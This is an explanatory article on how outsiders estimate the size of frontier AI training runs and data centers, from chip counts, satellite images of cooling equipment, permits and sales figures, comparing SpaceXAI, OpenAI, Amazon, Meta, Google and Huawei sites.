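# Who is running the largest AI training runs: the public evidence on xAI, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic

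## What a training run is and how its size is measured

A training run is the calculation that produces an AI model. For a large model, it takes thousands of specialized chips weeks or months. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations in it. The companies with the largest runs seldom publish this number, so outsiders estimate it from satellite images, building permits, chip purchases, financial filings and executives' remarks.

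The public evidence in late 2026 does not single out one leader, because a company can lead in the size of its site, training run or chip fleet while trailing in another. SpaceXAI, called xAI until it combined with SpaceX, owns the largest site. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose databases supply most of the public figures, ranks the company's Colossus 2 data center in Memphis first by electrical power and computing capacity. OpenAI has the largest run by outside estimates, which produced GPT-6 Astra. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* quotes an interview in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips. Google owns a very large fleet of chips spread over many sites.

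Forecasters follow training computation closely because its growth has driven much of the progress in AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. For the leading language models, Epoch AI estimates growth of about fivefold a year since 2020. Rivals, investors and governments want to know which company is ahead. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation.

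### Chips, clusters, sites and fleets

Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs) made by Nvidia. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Amazon deploys its own, called Trainium. A cluster is a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one training job.

A site is one data center campus, which may hold one or more clusters. Epoch AI treats buildings as a single data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart) and share a hardware owner or an operator. The buildings may not be networked together, so the total number of chips at a site may be larger than the number that can work on one model.

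A developer's fleet is every AI chip it can use, owned or rented, at all sites. Ownership is a poor guide to a fleet's size because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, while Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with outside customers and Google's other products. One developer may also use a site that another owns. A June 2026 Epoch AI table lists SpaceXAI as the owner of its older site, Colossus 1, and Anthropic as the user.

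The size of a developer's largest site also doesn't reliably indicate the size of its whole fleet of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), SpaceXAI probably had the smallest fleet of the five big American developers at the end of 2025, with about a third of OpenAI's computing capacity. Less than a year later, it owned the world's largest site.

The size of a training run is the total number of operations it performs, which depends on how many chips took part and for how long. This differs from the size of a cluster, site or fleet, which is measured as a speed, in operations per second. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site, the largest at the time, could complete 23 runs every month the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.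 This doesn't show that anyone used the site for 23 such runs, or for one run 23 times as large, because chips also have to serve customers and run experiments. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing capacity about evenly between serving users and all of its research and training.

### What the chips do during a run

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model receives text and other data split into small pieces called tokens and predicts each next token. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens more likely. This process continues for trillions of tokens.

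In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behavior more likely. This stage used to be a small addition to pretraining, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes it as growing much faster than pretraining.

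Inference means running the finished model to answer users or do work. The parameters no longer change. Inference does not count toward the size of a training run, though it competes with training for the same chips.

The figure usually given for a run's size includes both training stages of the final run but not the earlier experiments, although people can disagree about what to include.

### Counting from the hardware

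There are two standard ways to calculate a run's size. Both appear in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain to developers how to work out their own totals. The result is in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers such as 3.14. The first method starts from the hardware:

size of run = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilization × time in seconds

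Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieves. It is well below 100 percent because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large runs.

Take 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, each with a peak speed of 2.5×10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Suppose that they run for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 35 percent utilization:

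100,000 × 2.5×10^15 × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6.8×10^26 FLOP

The chip count is similar to Brockman's figure for GPT-6 Astra. The utilization and the duration are assumptions, and the total depends on them as much as on the number of chips. Halving either the utilization, to 17.5 percent, or the duration, to 45 days, reduces the total to 3.4×10^26. Halving both reduces it to 1.7×10^26, a quarter of the first result, with the same hardware.

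An outsider needs four numbers, and executives tend to disclose only the first, the number of GPUs. Even that number can be ambiguous, because Nvidia sells the GB200 as a "superchip" containing two GPUs and the GB200 NVL72 as a server containing 72. The example counts single GPUs; if the 100,000 were superchips, the total would double. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that GPT-6 Astra had trained on "~100K+ Nvidia Grace Blackwell NVLink72", and PC Gamer took this to mean server racks. At 72 GPUs each, that would be 7.2 million GPUs, roughly twelve times what Colossus 2 could supply. Huang almost certainly meant 100,000 GPUs, which is also what Brockman said. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that industry sources who use such phrases usually mean single GPUs.

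The manufacturer's data sheet lists a chip's peak speed, but that speed depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, so an outsider has to know or guess the format. Estimates usually combine reported facts with assumptions. For example, OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a 2020 image model, took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an earlier Nvidia chip. This figure covers both the number of chips and the training time. Epoch AI then assumed 16-bit numbers and 30 percent utilization to estimate that the run used 8.1×10^21 FLOP.

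Duration is often the hardest of the four to determine, though it has a practical limit. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later with better ones can overtake a very long run. Epoch AI estimates that it stops making sense to extend a run beyond around nine months. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days, and the training time of leading models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. An estimate of a run's size based only on its chips could be wrong by a factor of three because of duration alone.

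### Counting from the model

The second method ignores the hardware and counts the operations that the model itself requires. For pretraining:

size of run ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterward takes about four more. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. For these models, the calculation includes only the active parameters, which are those used for a given token.

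The European Commission gives the example of a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by 6 gives about 7.5×10^22 FLOP. The 100,000-chip run above is about 9,000 times larger. If it were all pretraining, it could train a model with one trillion active parameters on about 113 trillion tokens, or one with half as many parameters on twice as many tokens, so the model's size can't be worked out from the total alone.

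This method needs only the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, with no guess about utilization, so Epoch AI prefers it when those figures are available. Developers of the largest closed models usually don't publish them, and outsiders can't find them in satellite images or building permits. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which much of the computation goes into generating attempts, so even exact counts of parameters and tokens would give too low a total for a recent model.

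When neither method works, Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training computation from its test scores, by comparing them with the scores of models whose training computation it knows. This is weaker evidence, because a developer with better methods or data can reach the same score with less computation.

Published estimates are correspondingly uncertain. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures, explains that an estimate labelled "confident" should be within a factor of 3 of the truth nine times out of ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. Outsiders might therefore be unable to tell which of two companies' runs was larger, even if one was twice the size of the other. The European Commission expects developers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30 percent.

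### Computing capacity and electrical power

Companies use different chips, so counting chips is a bad way to compare sites or fleets. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, named after an Nvidia chip that was standard in 2023 and 2024. A chip's value in H100e is its peak speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, and a fleet's size is the total for all its chips. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. The GB200 chips in the worked example are about 2.5 times as fast, so 100,000 of them equal roughly 250,000 H100e.

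The conversion is based only on peak speed, but chips also differ in memory and software reliability. Epoch AI regards H100e as approximate, though more accurate for training than for other uses.

The other common measure is electrical power. IT power is the peak draw of the computing equipment alone. Facility power adds cooling and other overhead, usually another 20 to 50 percent. The 99 data centers in Epoch AI's database total 15.7 gigawatts of IT power and 20.4 gigawatts of facility power. An announcement of a "one-gigawatt" data center could refer to either measure. If it refers to facility power, the computing equipment can draw about 670 to 830 megawatts.

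Power is easier to see from outside than chips are, because cooling equipment shows up in satellite images and generators need permits. It is a less direct measure of computing, since some chips do far more work per watt than others. These are the five largest sites by IT power in late November 2026, on Epoch AI's estimates, with the ratio between the two measures added:

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) | H100e per MW |
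|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has about a quarter more power than Abilene, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, but about a fifth less computing capacity. Earlier the same month, which site ranked first also depended on the measure. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts, against 946 for Colossus 2, while Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page called Colossus 2 the world's largest by computing capacity. Computing capacity per megawatt can differ much more among smaller sites. In Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*,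 Lake Mariner, a site with Google's TPUs that Anthropic uses, has 293,000 H100e of computing capacity on 210 megawatts. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 81,000 on 170 megawatts, about a third as much per megawatt.

According to the same log, Abilene's IT power rose by 206 megawatts at the start of November, when it gained 100,800 chips of a slightly newer Nvidia model. The run in the worked example would need about that much power, which is a quarter of Abilene's current total and a sixth of Colossus 2's.

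## How outsiders estimate the size of a data center

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. At a large AI data center, much of the equipment that removes this heat stands outdoors, on the roof or beside the building, where a satellite can photograph it. Epoch AI counts this equipment to estimate a site's power, then uses that figure to estimate its computing capacity. Analysts can also work out from suppliers' accounts how many chips Nvidia and its competitors have sold and who bought them.

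### From cooling equipment to computing capacity

Epoch AI learns of most sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. It has found some by accident, such as the Amazon and Microsoft data centers its researchers noticed while looking nearby for part of Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. When the researchers know only which county a site is in, they search free satellite images of that county. They found Amazon's buildings in Madison County, Mississippi, this way and confirmed the find by comparing them with a known Amazon data center in Indiana.

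Analysts can distinguish a data center from a similar-looking warehouse in satellite images by its combination of cooling units (rectangular boxes with fans on top), rows of backup generators along the building, and an electrical substation. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were completed. Counting fans requires images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less across, so Epoch AI buys these from companies such as Vantor and Airbus or commissions new ones.

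The researchers then estimate how much heat the cooling units can remove. They collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, or about 212 megawatts by the industry's standard conversions.

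Some of the heat comes from power supplies and lighting, so IT power is a little lower than the cooling capacity:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch AI estimates facility power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for other owners, unless it has better information about the site.

A unit's true cooling capacity could be twice the model's figure or half of it, depending on how the operator runs it, according to the manufacturers' specifications. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, and in other cases they were between 77 and 118 percent of a reference figure from another source. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had used the reference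 figures to tune it. More generally, they found that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time.

Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can cause much bigger errors. The model first gave 1.5 gigawatts for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside even though one building can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

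The next step is to decide which chips are inside. If nobody has disclosed this, Epoch AI looks at what the owner was probably buying about three months before the building opened. For a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia B200s. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mixture of two generations of TPU. The rest is arithmetic:

number of chips = IT power ÷ IT power per chip

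computing capacity in H100e = number of chips × H100e per chip

IT power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the server and the equipment around it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the server power for one GPU in a GB200 system at 1,833 watts. Adding 14 percent for other IT equipment brings the total to about 2,090 watts. One H100e is 1.979×10^15 operations per second. The table applies these conversions to an imaginary site with 100 megawatts of IT power. The power figure for Huawei's Ascend 910C follows from Epoch AI's estimates for the Horinger site described below.

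| Chip | IT power per chip (W) | Peak speed (H100e) | Capacity of a 100 MW site (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | 69,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 | 2.53 | 121,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | 75,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,570 | 0.76 | 48,000 |

An analyst who assumed H100s at a site full of GB200s would underestimate its computing capacity by more than 40 percent, even with a perfect figure for power. When a company discloses its chip count, Epoch AI uses it to estimate the site's power. It trusts this estimate more than one based on cooling equipment, but it seldom has a chip count.

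### A worked example: Huawei's Horinger campus

Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips, and its campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the country's largest AI data centers. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's capacity from satellite images and public sources.

The campus has three zones, North, South and West, with nearly identical three-story buildings, but those in the North have far fewer cooling towers. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power for their size as the industry average, so Cottier and Bye concluded that the North buildings were unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out. They used the cooling model to estimate a combined IT power of 286 megawatts for the four remaining buildings that appeared complete, two in the South and two in the West.

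That is what the buildings could support if they were full. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies that capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use across the wider Horinger New Area development zone. This reduces the total to 216 megawatts.

The researchers next looked for signs that the buildings were running and found them at three of the four. In one image, what appears to be condensed water vapor hangs above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have colored "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves between the moments when the satellite records different colors. Cars were also parked outside one building. For the fourth building, a local government announcement mentioned a completion filing around September 23, 2026, and Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers.

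| Building | Operating by | IT power (MW) | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (West) | June 2025 | 42 | 19,000 |
| 4 (South) | May 2026 | 45 | 22,000 |
| 5 (South) | August 2026 | 83 | 40,000 |
| 2 (West) | December 2026 (expected) | 46 | 23,000 |

Cottier and Bye based their assumptions about the chips on estimates of what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. Those estimates suggested a mix of Ascend 910C chips and older 910Bs in the first building and only 910Cs in the others. At 170 megawatts, the three running buildings would hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs. Each 910C counts as 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs supply about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000.

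The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, almost a fourfold range. The occupancy rate alone could change the estimate substantially, because it covers the whole district and Huawei's own buildings may be fuller or emptier. If every rack were in use, the three buildings would have about 107,000 H100e. As a check, Cottier and Bye compared their chip count with estimates of Huawei's total sales and found that Horinger would have used about 11 percent of the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026. That share is plausible, but the check is weak because they had already used the same sales estimates to decide which chip to assume.

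This much uncertainty doesn't matter for some comparisons, because even the top of the range is far below the estimate for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2. But Colossus 2 has about 20 percent more IT power than Amazon's New Carlisle site on Epoch AI's figures, a gap well within the usual error of a cooling-based estimate. Researchers need documents as well as images to rank sites that close together.

### Permits, utilities and company statements

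In the United States, a company needs local permits to build a data center, and many local governments put the applications online, often before there is anything to photograph. The applications can contain blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of planned buildings.

Air quality permits are especially useful. Nearly every data center has emergency diesel generators, and because these pollute the air, the permit lists how many there are and how much power each can supply. Operators often install enough to run the whole site at its peak, in which case their total capacity is a good estimate of facility power. Epoch AI warns that this is becoming less reliable at the largest AI sites, some of which have much less backup than they would need to run the whole site. Gas turbines also need air permits, whether they are the main source of electricity or a reserve.

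Utilities and grid operators also supply figures. MISO, which runs the grid across much of the central United States, reported large new customers in 2024, many of them data centers. Tax agreements can help too. One between the developer Crusoe and a local authority gave details of Crusoe's Goodnight data center.

Companies sometimes disclose details that photographs can't show. Crusoe's 2024 impact report gave the power capacity and number of GPUs for Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that OpenAI uses. Elon Musk has posted several times about the two Colossus sites. When a credible chip count is available, outsiders don't have to guess which chip a site uses from the owner's purchases, though some of the chips counted may not have been delivered yet.

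Epoch AI had six sources for the power of the Abilene data center, including direct reports and calculations from cooling equipment and chips. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 the most trustworthy. The highest estimate was 37 percent above the lowest, even though the site is unusually well documented.

Permits describe plans, which can change. For example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of Fairwater, in Wisconsin, in January 2025. Researchers use recent images to see how much of a plan the company has built and decide whether to believe the permit's schedule.

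### Checking announcements against images

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined what satellite monitoring can achieve. Its author, a trained imagery analyst, studied a data center under construction at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and the original Colossus in Memphis, which was already running. The study is not fully independent of Epoch AI, because its author had worked on Epoch's satellite annotations and used its data.

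The study compares images of the Ajman site from May 2024 to November 2025 with announcements from Khazna, the company building it. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that construction had begun, and an image from the previous day confirms this. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete. But an image from April 3 shows that the foundations were still unfinished, and what look like the steel structures were only nearing completion in August. The study notes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures."

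The schedule slipped too. Khazna first promised the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to complete the initial phase in December 2026. Anyone who relied on the original announcement would have counted 100 megawatts of capacity more than a year too early.

The Federation of American Scientists compared images of xAI's Memphis site with permits and utility records. The permits covered 15 temporary gas turbines in 2024, but photographs from an airplane showed 35 at the site by April 2025, which the Federation calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12. Anyone estimating the site's power in the spring of 2025 from the permits alone would have missed more than half the turbines.

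The author also tried to estimate the capacity of a substation. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had published an annotated image showing a small existing substation of 8 megawatts and a planned one of 150. A third looked about as large as the planned one, so the author inferred that it would supply another 150 megawatts. The utility had announced in May 2025 that xAI had requested an additional 150 megawatts. The inference was sound, but it depended on the utility's figure for the planned substation because the image showed only relative sizes.

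Imagery is much less useful for measuring activity at a finished site than for tracking construction, because construction changes large areas of ground and a completed building looks much the same from month to month. Clouds can block the view. Recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, and free ones are often old or blurred. Small data centers in ordinary commercial buildings may have no distinctive visible features.

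In late 2024, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because it is hard to tell from them how many chips a data center has, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists largely agrees about equipment indoors, but defends imagery as a way to verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. To show how broad these estimates are, it cites Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus, which range from roughly 200 to 500 megawatts, against a published figure of 300.

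### Counting chips through sales

Researchers can use sales figures to account for chips at sites they haven't found. Nvidia doesn't regularly publish how many chips it sells, but it reports its revenue every quarter. To estimate the number sold, Epoch AI splits Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, based on Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated price.

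Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. H100s and the similar H200s brought in roughly 80 percent of its AI chip revenue that year. At Epoch AI's central price estimate for 2024, about $28,200 per chip, those sales would amount to around 2.9 million chips. Epoch AI considers prices from $25,000 to $32,000 plausible, which would give a range of 2.6 to 3.3 million. Prices are uncertain because big buyers get discounts and Nvidia sometimes sells complete servers instead of individual chips.

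Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since disclosed figures that can be used to check Epoch AI's estimates. Through October 2025, the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next, Blackwell, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The Blackwell estimate was about 15 percent too low, which is still close for a count derived from revenue and secondhand prices. Huang gave the Blackwell figure as 6 million GPUs because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately.

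The evidence for other chips varies. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which handles the physical design and arranges for the chips to be made. Epoch AI therefore estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements to investors, and the price of a TPU from its production cost and Broadcom's probable profit margin. The estimate of Google's total depends on more assumptions than the estimate of Nvidia's. Amazon has disclosed how many Trainium2 chips it deployed. For Huawei, Epoch AI combines outside analysts' estimates of shipments.

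Epoch AI also compares estimated chip output with the supply of components. It uses the revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, to estimate how many silicon wafers were produced, and it also estimates how much advanced packaging and memory was available. If the estimated number of chips would have required more components than the industry could supply, the sales figures must be too high. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes another project, launched in October 2026, that uses customs records to estimate how many chips have reached each country.

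Assigning the chips to companies is harder. Nvidia's filings mention customers who account for a large part of its revenue, but *estimates of gpu or equivalent*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the direct customers are mostly middlemen such as Dell, which assemble servers and sell them on. For fiscal 2024, Nvidia disclosed that one unnamed indirect customer accounted for about 19 percent of revenue. Its filing for fiscal 2026 mentions an "AI research and deployment company" that brought in meaningful revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words, but the filing gives no number of chips.

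Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates of each large buyer's share of Nvidia's revenue. It adjusts these for the buyer's capital spending and for the lower prices that the largest customers pay. It then repeats the calculation many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from plausible ranges, to see how much the answer varies. Much of the best analyst research is available only for purchase. Epoch AI's free figures rely on what analysts share publicly, and it advises against treating them as a substitute for the paid research.

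Estimates of a company's chip purchases are not always independent of estimates based on satellite images of its data centers. Epoch AI derives its estimate of xAI's purchases from the company's data centers, and it bases its Amazon figure partly on Amazon's sites. Agreement between the purchase and site totals is therefore weak evidence that the xAI estimates are accurate, but it would corroborate the estimates for Microsoft or Meta. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI uses only independent purchase data when it decides which chips are in a building.

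### The earlier dataset and today's coverage

Before the satellite work, the best public record was the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which Pilz and Heim compiled with two researchers from Epoch AI. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each on a single campus and with at least 1 percent of the computing performance of the leading system at the time. The team found systems mainly through company announcements, the Top500 list of supercomputers and records of notable AI models, then searched by hand for each one's chips, location and owner.

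"Trends in AI Supercomputers" measured growth among systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating. Their performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. Power needs doubled every year, and hardware costs rose almost as fast. Companies' share of total performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, as governments and universities fell behind. The United States had about 75 percent of total performance and China 15 percent.

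Colossus led in March 2025, with 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of roughly 300 megawatts. Colossus 2 now has more than five times the computing capacity that Colossus had then. That growth is faster than the trend of 2.5-fold a year, which would give less than a fivefold increase over 20 months.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, and about half the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs. Its dataset relies largely on announcements, so its coverage is more complete for companies that publicize their systems. Google seldom publicizes where it installs TPUs, so the dataset includes few of them, which is a serious weakness when comparing xAI with Google.

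Satellite images and permits reduce this bias, though their coverage was limited at first. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced a database of 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated the database's coverage at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Many of the missing sites are probably smaller than 100 megawatts. They are unlikely to include the world's largest site, but together they could add a great deal to the total for a company that spreads its chips across many sites.

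*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) describes a commercial database from the research firm SemiAnalysis that tracks more than 5,000 data centers outside China and over 1,000 inside it, including many that do no AI work. The paper notes that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

### What remains hidden

Satellite images can't show the chips under a data center's roof, so outsiders usually infer the type from the owner and the date. This inference may be wrong if the operator bought the chips earlier, received them late or has since replaced them. Images taken during construction occasionally show how many rows of racks the building will hold, but not what will go into them.

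It is only slightly easier to determine whether the chips are switched on. Moving fans, water vapor and the thermal images that Epoch AI sometimes gets from drones show that a cooling system is working, but not whether the building is using all its power or a third of it. The Federation of American Scientists notes that analysts can't read a fan's speed from a satellite image. Thermal satellites may eventually help. SatVu's HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across.

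Official figures may also help. On November 27, 2026, the US Energy Information Administration proposed an annual survey of data centers of one megawatt or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the aim is to replace estimates of electricity use with data from each facility. The agency is accepting comments until January 26, 2027, so the survey can't settle any current dispute.

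A data center's user is often harder to identify than its owner, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's rental terms for a particular site are often secret. Even when the main tenant is known, its contract may cover only part of the site. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips, but not who uses them.

Outsiders also cannot see whether a data center's user is training models or running them for users (inference). Some chips suit one job better than the other. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese buyers purchased about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20s, a chip with reduced performance made for the Chinese market. These amount to only 224,000 H100 equivalents, yet an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at inference. But most large sites have chips that can do both jobs. Huawei's own documents describe the servers at Horinger as suitable for both training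 and inference, and the cooling towers would look the same in either case.

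## The case for SpaceXAI: the largest single site

SpaceXAI's claim to lead depends on having more chips in one place than anyone else. SpaceX, which acquired xAI in February 2026, made the claim to investors in its *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its stock market listing. The *S-1/A* describes xAI as the first company to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster".

SpaceX appears to use "coherent" to mean that the chips can all work on one job. The chips in a training run have to exchange results after every batch of data, and each one sits idle until the others' results arrive. Long distances and slow links add to the idle time. A company with all its chips on one fast network can therefore use more of them to train a single model without losing utilization. SpaceX also attributes the quick progress of its Grok models to owning its training infrastructure outright; OpenAI and Anthropic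 mostly don't own theirs.

The company's older site, Colossus 1, shows how hard it is to do without such a network. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that SpaceX ran into delays in the connection and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centers. The newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, assumes that Colossus 1 holds 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. When a job is divided equally among chips of different speeds, the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones to finish.

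Those difficulties support SpaceX's reasoning about single sites, but they weaken its claim to a gigawatt cluster. The "approximately 1.0 gigawatt" in the prospectus is the total for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. If the two sites don't work well together, the largest coherent cluster was smaller than that. Even Colossus 2 may hold several clusters. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the prospectus as describing a cluster of about 110,000 GB200s, a second cluster of 110,000 GB300s, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more GB300s.

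SpaceX also stresses how fast it builds. It brought the first cluster at Colossus 1 online in 122 days and the first at Colossus 2 in 91, and it compares these times with an industry benchmark of about two years for a 100-megawatt data center on undeveloped land. The comparison favors SpaceX because it started from existing buildings at both sites, and the 91 days evidently leave out some of the preparation. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing at Colossus 2 to February 2025 and the first working cluster, with 239 megawatts of IT power, to October 19. That is almost eight months, which is still very quick for a site of that size. To get electricity sooner, xAI installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there.

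The site's estimated capacity doubled by April 2026 and doubled again by mid-June. By then, on Epoch AI's estimate, it had cost $35.8 billion.

### The ranking and the record since 2024

In Epoch AI's late-November ranking by computing capacity, Colossus 2 is about 45 percent ahead of Stargate Abilene, the second-largest site. By IT power, it leads New Carlisle by only about 20 percent, and that lead began later in November, when Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 by 300 megawatts.

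The record for largest site has changed hands often. Epoch AI calculates that the record computing capacity has doubled about every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in 2024. The table lists Epoch AI's estimate for each record, plus the latest figure for Colossus 2.

| Date | Site | Owner | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2024 | Papillion | Google | 80,000 |
| September 2, 2024 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 100,000 |
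| February 17, 2025 | Colossus 1 | xAI | 200,000 |
| June 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 300,000 |
| October 14, 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 370,000 |
| December 23, 2025 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 470,000 |
| February 27, 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 490,000 |
| March 23, 2026 | New Carlisle | Amazon | 690,000 |
| May 28, 2026 | Prometheus | Meta | 760,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,112,000 |
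| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 |

xAI held the record for more than nine months with Colossus 1, then lost it for almost a year while Amazon, Microsoft and Meta overtook one another. Colossus 2 won it back in June 2026 by a wide margin, with nearly half as much capacity again as Prometheus. But when the record doubles every seven months, a 45 percent lead is worth less than four months of growth.

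Epoch AI expects a third building to bring SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to about 1,824,000 H100e in early 2027. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026) reports that Musk is also extending the project to two data centers in Southaven, Mississippi, named Gun Range and Spam, by the end of 2026. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, September 2026) puts the company's planned total at about 1.44 million GPUs, though its working capacity has not always matched its announcements.

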